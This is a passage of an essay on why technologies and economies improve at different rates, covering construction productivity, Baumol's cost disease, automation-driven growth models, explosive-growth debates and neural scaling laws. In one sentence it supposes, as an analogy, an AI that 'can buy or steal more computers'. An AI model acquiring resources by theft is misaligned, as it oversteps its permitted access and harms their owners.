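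Construction in general has done even worse than a slow module in the bottleneck argument, which is assumed to improve a little. Goolsbee and Syverson (2023), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, report that output per worker, after subtracting the cost of materials, was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970. They also measured productivity in house-building by physical output, because faulty price statistics could produce a false decline, and found that it had stagnated or fallen.

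Buildings vary with the site, the weather and the local rules, and dozens of separate firms may work on each one. But this was also true before 1970, when American builders were becoming more productive, so these conditions can't by themselves explain why that growth stopped. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, propose that tighter land-use rules since then have kept projects small, which keeps builders small and gives them little reason to invest in better methods. On this account, regulation led to the weak effort to improve, and coupling between the parts of a house plays hardly any role. The evidence is strongest for American housing and may not apply to tunnels or power stations.

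These cases make it less likely that technical complexity explains slow progress. A chip is far more intricate than a house, but a chip maker can test a change thousands of times in one factory and sell the result worldwide. A builder who finds a better method has to apply it again under different conditions at every site.

### How widely improvement rates vary

Individual cases can support almost any conclusion, so larger samples are useful. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) uses cost records for 66 technologies. The costs of products such as milk and basic chemicals fell by a few per cent a year, while those of transistors and DNA sequencing fell by more than a third.

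Farmer and Lafond analysed only 53 of the 66 technologies because the other 13 showed no significant improvement. This suited their aim of forecasting technologies that do improve, but anyone who treats the 53 as typical will be too optimistic. The original 66 are also skewed towards success, because people keep long price records for products that sold for decades, and seldom have them for technologies that stalled early and disappeared.

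Singh and colleagues avoided most of this selection by estimating improvement rates for 1,757 fields that together cover about 97 per cent of US patents. The estimates range from about 2 per cent a year for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to more than 200 per cent for some kinds of network software. Most of the fastest fields are in software. But the study predicted these rates from patent citations rather than measuring them directly. Patents also contain little information about activities such as managing a building site, where much of the slow progress seems to occur.

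## How have whole economies grown despite slow sectors?

The American construction industry produced less per worker in 2020 than in 1970, yet income per person in the United States more than doubled over the same period. So a system can improve a great deal while some of its parts stagnate, as the commenter under Maxwell's post said. This example doesn't show whether economies also improve quickly or at an accelerating rate.

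The longest record comes from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who estimated the world's output back to the year 1. The table gives rounded growth rates from the estimates he published in the early 2000s.

| Period | Growth of world output |
|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01% a year |
| 1000–1500 | 0.15% a year |
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% a year |
| 1820–1870 | 0.9% a year |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% a year |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% a year |
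| 1950–1973 | 4.9% a year |
| 1973–2001 | 3.1% a year |

By these estimates, world output rose more than fiftyfold between 1820 and 2001. Growth sped up for most of the last thousand years, then slowed after 1973.

The early figures are weak because, for most of the world before 1820, Maddison had little to go on except rough population figures and the assumption that people lived close to subsistence. Another economic historian, Gregory Clark, has called these estimates fictions. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer found that for most of history the world's population grew faster the larger it was, and proposed that this was because more people have more ideas. That suggests growth accelerated smoothly, whereas Hanson sees long periods of steady growth, with sudden jumps when farming and industry began. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020),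 Ben Garfinkel argues that the data are too poor to settle the matter. Nobody disputes that growth was far faster in the last two centuries than in any earlier period.

In Kremer's account, the acceleration depended on population growth, because higher output supported more people, who then had more ideas. This feedback weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, and world population growth has slowed since the late 1960s. A machine has no such feedback unless it can use what it produces to get more parts.

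The American record is more reliable and shows no lasting acceleration. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) reports that US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. At that rate, it doubles every 35 years and rises about twentyfold over the whole period. The population also grew more than eightfold, so total output rose well over a hundredfold. The total gain is large, but the annual rate is not high by the standards of technology. Nordhaus found that the cost of computing fell by 31 to 47 per cent a year after 1945.

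### Barbers and shirtmakers

The economist William Baumol explained in 1967 how slow sectors affect the rest of an economy. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each of whom can make one shirt or give one haircut a day. People want one haircut for every shirt, so 50 workers make shirts and 50 cut hair. Then shirtmakers become 3 per cent more productive every year, while barbers' productivity stays the same.

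| Years | Shirts per worker | Barbers | Price of a haircut | Daily output | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 1 shirt | 50 of each | 1.5% a year |
| 23 | 2 | 67 | 2 shirts | 67 of each | 1.0% a year |
| 47 | 4 | 80 | 4 shirts | 80 of each | 0.6% a year |
| 78 | 10 | 91 | 10 shirts | 91 of each | 0.3% a year |

Haircuts become more expensive even though barbers work as well as ever. Barbers could earn more by making shirts, so barbershops have to match that wage, which they can do only by charging more. This rise in the cost of slow-improving services is called Baumol's cost disease. The name is a little misleading, since people in the example can afford more haircuts every year. But barbers' share of the workforce keeps growing, and total output can never more than double from its original level.

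The example assumes that people never buy extra shirts instead of haircuts (σ = 0). If people always spent half their income on each (σ = 1), 50 workers would stay in each trade. After 78 years, the workers would produce 500 shirts and 50 haircuts a day, and growth would still be about 1.5 per cent a year.

The American economy falls between these cases. Nordhaus's *Baumol's Diseases* examined US industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that stagnant industries became more expensive relative to the others, while their output fell behind. So people replaced some of the slow industries' products with other things, but not enough to stop those industries from taking a growing share of spending. This shift lowered the economy's overall productivity growth.

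### What the slow sectors cost

To estimate that loss, economists start from a theorem that Charles Hulten proved in 1978, which gives the effect of a small improvement in one industry on the whole economy. If the industry's sales equal 2 per cent of GDP and it becomes 1 per cent more efficient, total output rises by 2 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.02 per cent. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, points out that this is surprising because the calculation requires no separate information about who supplies whom or how easily buyers can switch to something else. In a perfectly competitive economy, the industry's sales already reflect both.

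The theorem is the economy's version of the earlier formula, in which a system's rate of improvement is the average of its modules' rates, weighted by their current shares. One difference is that sales add up to more than GDP, because flour is counted once when the miller sells it to the baker and again in the price of the bread.

Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares Walmart with electricity generation. Each had sales of about 4 per cent of US GDP, so the theorem implies that equal shocks to them would have equal effects on total output, but losing much of the electricity supply would do far more damage. When an industry's product is hard to replace, its share of spending rises as it becomes scarce, and each further loss reduces total output by more. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 per cent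 of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 per cent in 1979. The estimated loss of world output from that decade's oil shocks is 0.23 per cent when calculated with the 1972 share, and 0.61 per cent with the average of the two shares.

The same effect makes large improvements contribute less than the theorem implies, since an industry's share shrinks as its product becomes plentiful. Baqaee and Farhi calculated that if every US industry had kept its 1948 share of sales, total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) would have grown by 87 per cent between 1948 and 2014, or roughly 0.95 per cent a year. It actually grew by 68 per cent, or roughly 0.8 per cent a year.

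Not all of this loss is due to bottlenecks. People who become richer may spend more of their income on health care or restaurants, whatever happens to prices, and Baqaee and Farhi count that shift as well. The calculation also assumes that each industry would have improved at the same pace in either case.

Even if slow industries caused the whole loss, it is modest for 66 years, probably mainly because most industries improve at fairly similar rates. Their productivity growth differs by a few percentage points a year. In the earlier model, where each module improves at a constant rate, growth slows each year in proportion to the variance of those rates, so gaps ten times as wide make growth slow down a hundred times as fast. The American figure is therefore a poor guide to a system in which some modules improve by 40 per cent a year and others hardly at all.

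### A hundred million times the computing power

Computing is the only part of the economy that has improved this quickly for decades. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet "we are not 100 million times more productive". Income per person kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. Information technology's share of US value added (the value of output minus bought-in materials and services) fell from about 4.5 per cent in 2000 to about 3 per cent.

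Jones attributes both facts to weak links, the economists' name for bottleneck tasks. Computers "can invert matrices at lightning speed", but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. As computing became cheap, the tasks that remained scarce accounted for a larger share of income.

The small size of the computing sector explains part of the puzzle. Suppose computing starts at 3 per cent of the economy and σ is 1, so its share stays constant. A 100-million-fold improvement then multiplies output by 100,000,000^0.03, or about 1.7. Over fifty years, that would still account for more than half of 2 per cent annual growth. At σ = 0.5, computing's share would shrink almost to zero, and the same improvement would raise output by just 3 per cent, or 6 per cent if the people and equipment no longer needed in computing moved to other work.

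The actual share fell by only a third. Between 2000 and 2022, the cost of computation fell nearly a thousandfold on one of Coyle and Hampton's measures and a little more than tenfold on the other. If falling prices were the only reason for the smaller share, σ would be about 0.94 on the first measure and 0.82 on the second. This calculation is rough because information technology includes software and services, whose prices fell more slowly, and because some hardware manufacturing moved from America to Asia. It still suggests that computing is a much milder complement to the rest of the economy than "bottleneck" implies, perhaps because people kept finding new uses for it.

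Another explanation for the steady growth is that it would have slowed without computers. Jones raises this possibility too, and Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by an editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, suggests that it may have taken all the great inventions since 1870 just to keep growth at 2 per cent. Some evidence comes from the abstract of a talk hosted by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, which attributes half of the growth in US labour productivity from 2017 to 2024 to software and software research. But without software, some of the people and money behind it would have gone into other improvements, so growth might not have halved.

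Official statistics may also miss much of what computers provide, such as free maps and search engines, but that can't easily explain the whole puzzle. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, reports that productivity growth slowed by half or more across the rich countries. Syverson found in separate work that the slowdown was no larger in countries that relied more on digital technology. The three economists put more weight on delay, because firms need years to reorganise around a new technology. Electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy.

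These explanations are compatible, and separating them would require knowing how fast the economy would have grown without computers. The falling share of spending doesn't show that, but it does make it hard to argue that rapid progress in one sector will by itself speed up the whole economy.

### More researchers for the same growth

Steady growth has also needed a rapidly increasing research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an identity:

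growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues tested the common assumption that research productivity is constant. They divided research spending by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. The estimated increase ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which chip companies' spending was counted. Research on crop yields and on treatments for cancer and heart disease became less productive by about 5 per cent a year. In the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had fallen somewhat, so research productivity was down by a factor of 41.

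Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, an American think tank's comment on an early version of these results, argues that we should expect the next doubling of chip density to take more people than the first did. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense, and the next doubling adds as many transistors as all the earlier ones together. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, and say that a more accurate title for their paper would be a question about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

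These figures can be used to apply Maxwell's condition, which concerns how much harder each doubling is than the last. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an 18-fold rise in the research needed per doubling means each one took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. American productivity has doubled only about twice since the 1930s, so a 41-fold decline in research productivity means each doubling made further growth several times harder. If a technology did twice as much research each time it doubled in quality, its progress would accelerate if difficulty rose as slowly as it did for chips, but slow down if difficulty rose as fast as it did for the whole economy. Chips don't do their own research, but researchers had better computers every year, and the 14 per cent would presumably have been higher without them.

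*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that research has become less productive. It followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending rose, and faster growth in a firm's patents still came with about as large a gain in productivity as before. But the growth that firms achieved apart from their patents declined. In an earlier version of the study, as reported in the magazine Asterisk, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending was 50 per cent higher than in 1977, though the data vary too much to be sure of an increase. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar of research spending had tripled, where a breakthrough is a patent that differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones.

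Patents measure ideas imperfectly, since firms also file them to deter rivals or to use in bargaining. The two studies also define an idea differently. Bloom and colleagues count whatever raises productivity by a given percentage, while Fort and colleagues count inventions. Research could produce more inventions per dollar while each one adds less to the economy.

If Fort and colleagues are right, the bottleneck comes after the research stage. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, another American think tank, suggests several possibilities. Ideas may spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, slower growth of the workforce may mean fewer new companies, and large firms may use political influence to hold back competitors. Whether or not Fort and colleagues are right, more research alone has not been enough to make the American economy grow faster.

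### What an economy has that a machine lacks

An economy can grow by adding people and equipment. At 2 per cent a year, American income per person rose about 3.7-fold between 1948 and 2014, but total factor productivity rose only 1.68-fold. Most of the remainder came from more equipment per worker and from better-educated workers. Some of that equipment resulted from higher productivity, since richer people can invest more. The 1.68-fold rise is the better comparison for Maxwell's AI, which has to improve its software on the same hardware. Yudkowsky's AI, which can buy or steal more computers, is more like the whole economy.

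An economy can also automate tasks that are slow to improve. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that capital's productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's, so automation replaces a slower-improving method with a faster-improving one. Engineers do something similar when they move a function from a mechanical part into software.

People can use prices to find an economy's bottlenecks. Hulten's theorem implies that, in a competitive economy, each industry's sales show how much a small improvement there would be worth. Engineers can similarly find what slows a program by measuring how long it spends on each step, but they have no similarly convenient way to measure each module's share of the errors in a mind's judgement.

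Prices also give people a reason to act. When oil became expensive, millions of drivers and factory managers looked for ways to use less, and none of them needed to understand the whole economy. The parts of a machine don't respond this way unless someone designs them to. An AI that could inspect its own performance might look for its own bottlenecks, as Yudkowsky argued a rational agent would, but it would still have to find each remedy itself.

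Finally, an economy can keep working when individual firms fail. Baqaee and Farhi note that industries tend to be complements, whereas firms within an industry tend to be substitutes. People need both bread and electricity, but not any particular bakery. A better bakery can therefore take customers from a worse one without any change to the rest of the economy. Baqaee reports that firms gaining and losing suppliers can plausibly explain around half of Belgium's productivity growth from 2002 to 2018.

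A single machine usually has one module of each kind, and it fails if that module fails. But if the module has a standard connector, as disk drives do, several suppliers can compete to make it. So an economy is a better analogy for the industry that builds a machine than for the machine itself, and the analogy is weakest for an AI that has to improve itself in isolation.

Better software can run on every copy of a machine within days, whereas a better way of building houses has to spread through thousands of firms, whose workers need to learn it, and local authorities may forbid it. If American growth has stayed near 2 per cent partly because improvements spread slowly, that figure is not an upper limit for a system that can copy its improvements.

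## How fast could an economy grow if automation leaves some tasks undone?

Automation could stop slow barbers from holding back Baumol's economy, because a machine that cut hair could get faster every year. Aghion, Jones and Jones model how much growth this could produce in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), treating AI as a continuation of earlier automation.

The analysis starts from an older model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which making goods requires many different tasks. People do each task until someone automates it, and then machines do it. Zeira assumed that σ is 1, so each task always takes the same share of spending. Automating a task then permanently moves its share of income from workers to the owners of machines. If the tasks were equally important, capital's share of income would rise in step with the share of tasks automated.

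In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines did about 33 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. But capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 per cent.

The numbers fit better if the tasks are complements. Each newly automated task still adds to capital's share, but the tasks that machines already do take a shrinking share of spending as their output gets cheaper. The two effects can roughly cancel out for decades.

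Automation also makes the remaining workers more valuable. When machines take over a task, the people who did it can move to the tasks that still need people. Suppose people are equally productive at every task. Halving the number of human tasks then has the same effect as making every worker 2^(1/(1−σ)) times as productive, which is 2.7 times at σ = 0.3. If firms automate 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, the effect is like a 2.4 per cent annual rise in workers' productivity (1.7 divided by 0.7), even if nobody gets better at any task. Steady growth therefore requires automation to keep reaching new tasks, but not to speed up.

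Jones and Tonetti extend the model in two ways. Machines and people can each improve at a different rate at every task, and a firm automates a task once a machine becomes the cheaper way to do it. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the gain comes only afterwards, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have.

### Making some tasks free

The simplest use of the model is to ask what would happen if the tasks that now account for a share s of costs became free and unlimited. Jones and Tonetti's answer is

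gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the gain is 1/(1−s). Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, might be a third.

| σ | Gain from free software | Gain from free cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also reports a 19 per cent gain, from Jones's published essay, but in that essay cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives the same gain at σ = 0.2 because the larger share and the stronger complementarity happen to offset each other.

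Amdahl's law also gives 1/(1−s), but its whole gain comes from spending the saved time on the remaining steps. Jones and Tonetti's formula assumes that the remaining tasks get no extra labour or equipment. That assumption matters little for software, but making cognitive work free would release the workers who now earn half of all wages. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 per cent instead of 19. Many of them would lack the skills for those tasks, as many accountants would for electrical work, so the true figure probably lies between the two and would rise as people retrained.

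### What the American record suggests

To find out how much automation contributed to past growth, Jones and Tonetti split the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

TFP growth = b + capital's share × (machines' rate − people's rate)

Here b is the growth from people getting better at their tasks, plus growth from any general improvement that helps both people and machines. The two rates are how fast machines and people each improve at their own tasks.

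For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Official statistics put TFP growth at 1.2 per cent a year. They also imply that workers' effective productivity grew by 2.3 per cent a year.
2. Automating 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year would by itself account for 2.4 points of growth in workers' effective productivity.
3. That leaves about −0.1 for b, so people hardly improved at individual tasks, or something else offset their improvement.
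4. Machines must therefore account for nearly all TFP growth. Since capital's share averaged 35 per cent, machines improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

The figure of 3.6 is a minimum because Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They base this assumption on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, are often hard for machines. In the five industries they studied separately, the minimum ranged from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computer manufacturing.

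The weak point is the automation rate, because no official statistics track which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked a research tool built on ChatGPT to list a hundred or more essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true automation rate were half the tool's estimate, the minimum for private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method could no longer establish whether machines improved meaningfully faster than people. A lower σ also reduces the minimum, to 2.2 points at σ = 0.1. The claim that machines improve at least 3 points a year faster is therefore less certain than "at least" suggests.

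The same method implies that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87 per cent of later TFP growth would have disappeared. The remaining human tasks would have held everything else back. If this estimate is roughly right, the American economy overcame its bottlenecks mainly by automating slow human tasks, and much less by having people do them faster.

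### From 2 per cent growth to 13

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines, and better machines raise output. They use Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Jones and Tonetti run two main scenarios. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in computer manufacturing. In both, people get 0.5 per cent better at their tasks each year, a figure they chose by judgement.

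The numbers have changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti's January draft had only the first scenario. They added the second in the March draft, where they caution that the results are preliminary, and Jones presented newer results in a talk on 1 May. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, σ is 0.2 in a version of the paper that has the same top growth rate as the talk.

| | January | March | May |
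|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| History continues: income above trend, 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| History continues: income above trend, 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Moore's Law everywhere: growth in 2030 | – | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Moore's Law everywhere: growth in 2040 | – | 9.6% | 13.0% |

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) summarises the January result as output being 4 per cent higher by 2040. This means 4 per cent above the trend, in which growth stays at its initial rate of about 2 per cent a year. Income per person would be roughly 50 per cent higher than in 2020.

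The first scenario hardly changes even though σ falls by more than half, because the estimates of how fast machines improve also change so that each version reproduces the same economic history. The second scenario changes more. By 2040, income is about 2.4 times the trend in the March draft and 3.2 times in the May talk. The March draft's introduction is also inconsistent with its income figures. It says that growth in the first scenario reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, but the figures imply that this happens around 2050.

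Long-run growth depends on whether machines can take over the last few tasks. If people always have to do some of them, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can take over every task, growth accelerates without limit. In the second scenario, income then becomes infinite before 2060, which means that the model stops applying. In the first scenario, the two cases look the same for the next 75 years.

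In a middle case, the share of tasks done by humans keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The outcome then depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If total output rises by 1 per cent, research spending also rises by 1 per cent, the stock of ideas eventually rises by a third of 1 per cent, and output per person rises by Φ per cent. As with Yudkowsky's k, growth settles down if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1.

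In the March draft, Φ is 2.06 for "Moore's Law everywhere" and 0.95 if history continues. At 0.95, growth would approach 19 per cent a year very slowly. But Φ depends on capital's long-run share of income, which the draft puts at 36 per cent. If the share were 38 per cent and nothing else changed, Φ would be 1.01 and growth would eventually explode, as it did in the January draft. Seventy years of data can't distinguish such similar values, so the model is far more informative about the next few decades than about whether growth ever explodes.

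### What the critics dispute

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that the experts they surveyed disagreed about growth mostly because they differed over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how soon it would arrive.

Coey mainly objects to fitting the model to more than 40 years of data when much of what people know about AI comes from the last three to five. AI may make it easier to combine earlier discoveries or to choose which experiments to run, and either would change the parameters that describe how research works. "Moore's Law everywhere" partly addresses this by assuming a break with the past. But it uses the same equation for research, so the relationship between effort and discovery stays the same even if machines become much better.

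Coey also points out that ideas in the model improve machines in general, whereas companies have strong reasons to work on the tasks that hold them back. Hassler and colleagues found that energy research changed direction in this way after the oil shocks. But companies have always had a reason to automate their most expensive tasks, so the historical automation rate already includes that effort. Coey's objection is stronger if AI makes research easier to redirect.

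Coey suggests two more changes. The model treats people and machines as perfect substitutes within a task, so a better computer never makes a person better at the work they still do. If AI helps nurses or electricians do their jobs, the human tasks would improve faster than the assumed 0.5 per cent a year. AI systems that work like digital employees might also multiply faster than ordinary equipment, which in the model is built from a fixed 20 per cent of output. Coey concedes that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

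Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, mainly because of robots. Jones and Tonetti name several tasks that people will probably still do for decades, including calming a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building and teaching kindergarten. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. Bayesian Investor's evidence is that AI systems now learn skills that transfer between tasks, and that they complete steadily longer tasks in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

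Jones gives two examples of jobs that proved harder to automate than such tests suggest. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better than they could. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Driverless cars completed a desert race organised by an American defence agency in 2005, but 20 years later they had not replaced most drivers. But both examples involve AI built for one purpose, so they are weaker evidence about systems that can learn many tasks.

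Bayesian Investor also argues that once human labour no longer limits growth, other things will, such as energy, and that σ will then stop mattering. Energy could plausibly become the limit, but σ would still matter because the formula applies to any scarce input. An economy short of electricity can be as constrained as one short of nurses. A new bottleneck does change how fast the scarce input can grow. Machines can build power stations and more machines, whereas the number of people grows by about 1 per cent a year in Jones and Tonetti's model. Land and some minerals are harder to increase than machines or people. Permits and political decisions may also take as long as before, regardless of how many robots are available.

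*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, represents some of these limits directly. In the model, AI automates more tasks as computing power and software improve, but building computing hardware or other equipment faster costs more. Growth can be slow even if AI can do every task, because factories take time to build. Users can choose their own values for these costs, so the model is better suited to comparing assumptions than to determining which are right.

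The remaining dispute is less about the theory than about whether, and when, the last few per cent of tasks will be automated. Jones and Tonetti list *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) among the works that argue explosive growth is possible if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Their own model leads to the same conclusion, because when machines can do everything, output depends only on machines, which can make more machines and improve them. Jones thinks growth can accelerate substantially only once "the vast majority" of weak links have been removed.

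The model defines those tasks by what production needs, which is debatable because many people will prefer a human priest or footballer whatever robots can do. That preference would keep some human jobs, and perhaps a large share of spending, but it need not stop machines from building power stations or designing chips. Whether it slows growth depends on whether people also want more of the human services. Industry could grow fast while measured living standards rise slowly.

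### Feedback between sectors

The model has only one stock of ideas, so it can't show one kind of research speeding up another. The economist Anton Korinek gives this effect more weight. According to a digest published by ShanghaiTech University, he describes three feedbacks that reinforce one another. One of them runs through the whole economy, where AI could design drugs or help control fusion experiments. Korinek argues that automating a moderate share of research could be enough for explosive growth. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), by Korinek, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, examines the question.

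Two sectors that improve each other can sustain accelerating growth even if neither could do so alone. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in AI software leads to a further 0.6 per cent improvement in software and a 0.5 per cent improvement in chips, and that a 1 per cent improvement in chips leads to a further 0.6 per cent in chips and 0.5 per cent in software. If only software benefits from the feedback, each round of improvement is 0.6 times as large as the last, and the improvements fade out. If both sectors improve by 1 per cent together, each then gains a further 1.1 per cent (0.6 from itself and 0.5 from the other), and the next round is larger still.

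In McNerney's model, links between modules slow improvement, but here a link means that improving one sector gives another better tools. Chips and software have links of both kinds.

The 0.6 and 0.5 are unlikely to stay constant, however. Better software speeds up chip development most while design is the bottleneck. If building factories then takes most of the time, the same improvement in software helps less, and the total can drop below 1. Complementary tasks weaken the feedback this way in every sector, so an early estimate may be too high. An estimate based on the whole economy's past can also be too low, because it averages a few strongly linked sectors with many weakly linked ones.

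### What productivity figures can show so far

American output per hour worked outside farming rose 2.9 per cent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a note from the investment firm GSFM. That continued a trend of stronger growth since 2023.

Economists disagree about whether AI has helped raise productivity. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had expected gains from AI to show up in national statistics soon, and by March 2026 saw signs of them in data that had just been revised sharply upwards. GSFM suspects that most of the increase came from heavy spending on data centres, which adds to output but needs few workers, while employment hardly grew in 2025. Output per hour can rise this way even if AI has not yet made its users more productive. Syverson (2026) concluded in August that economists cannot yet be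 certain whether AI affects economy-wide productivity.

In the scenario where history continues, the uncertainty is unavoidable. In the May version, income is only 4 per cent above trend after 20 years, so the extra growth in 2026 would be roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which is smaller than ordinary revisions to the statistics. Jones and Tonetti cite two forecasts for the current decade that are also small. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.7. An effect of 0.7 points might become visible after several years, but economists would still have to separate it from the business cycle and the data-centre boom.

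The figures do count against the "Moore's Law everywhere" scenario with its original dates. Growth in that scenario rises from 4.7 per cent in 2020 to 7.3 per cent by 2030. That implies around 6 per cent in 2026, about twice the recent growth of output per hour. A supporter could reply that the acceleration began later, with the AI systems of the last few years, and shift the whole path five or ten years later. A few more years of growth near 3 per cent would make even that version harder to defend.

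No current figure can show whether some tasks will always need people, because if historical trends continue, growth in the model is almost the same either way until late this century. The evidence has to come from checking which tasks machines have taken over and whether they are taking over the rest faster than before.

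## Is an AI model a system of many unlike modules?

Maxwell's argument assumes that intelligence consists of many different modules that designers have to improve one by one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes today's models differently in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In his view, their intelligence comes from training a program to predict a very large body of data, which is a much simpler process. Modern AI may look from afar like a diverse set of techniques, each aimed at a particular ability, but he thinks most of these techniques only harness that intelligence.

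In pretraining, developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The pretraining loss measures how badly the network predicts text it has not seen. For example, a loss of 2 means it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14 per cent (e^−2).

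Predicting text well takes many different abilities. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that continuing a conversation between two physicists requires some physics, and that continuing "2534 + 7261 =" requires arithmetic. Engineers don't have to build a module for each, because a single training run adjusts the parameters in response to errors in both. A larger network or a better training method can therefore improve many skills at once. Amdahl's law doesn't limit such an improvement as long as every module improves.

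Pachocki's claim mainly challenges the fourth premise of the bottleneck argument, that designers have to improve the modules separately. It leaves open whether a trained model contains many unlike modules.

### How loss falls with size and data

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve as models get larger and train on more text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind fitted a formula that researchers still use as a starting point:

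L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L∞ is the loss that remains however large N and D become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β from experiments. Developers call such formulas scaling laws.

The 2020 paper reported an exponent of 0.076 for model size and left out L∞. On those figures, and with enough data, each doubling of the parameters reduces the loss by about 5 per cent (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95). Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

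The formula contains a bottleneck, because the terms for size and data add up like the times in Amdahl's law. If each accounts for half of the loss above L∞, even an infinitely large model could remove only half of that loss without more data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a formula for when new text is scarce, in which the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of unique data. But size and data affect every skill, so relieving a shortage of either helps the whole model. That is much easier than finding a separate improvement for each of hundreds of modules.

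### Many skills can add up to a smooth curve

Using a quantization model based on three assumptions, Michaud and colleagues show that a smooth curve could come from a very large number of separate skills, not only from a single ability that grows gradually.

1. A model has to learn many separate facts and skills, which they call quanta. It has either learned a given quantum or not.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
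3. The frequencies with which predictions need the quanta follow a power law. The share of predictions that need the k-th quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1).

In the simplest case, each prediction depends on one quantum, and learning any quantum helps equally wherever a prediction needs it. Once the model has learned the first n quanta, the only avoidable errors left are on predictions that need a later one. Adding up their shares gives

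L − L∞ ∝ n^−α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss above L∞ falls as N^−α. The loss falls in steps, but there are so many small ones that the curve looks smooth.

Training also concentrates on the current bottleneck without anyone having to identify it. Until the network learns them, the most common skills cause the most errors and so have the largest influence on the parameters. A skill that the network never learns raises the loss only on the predictions that need it.

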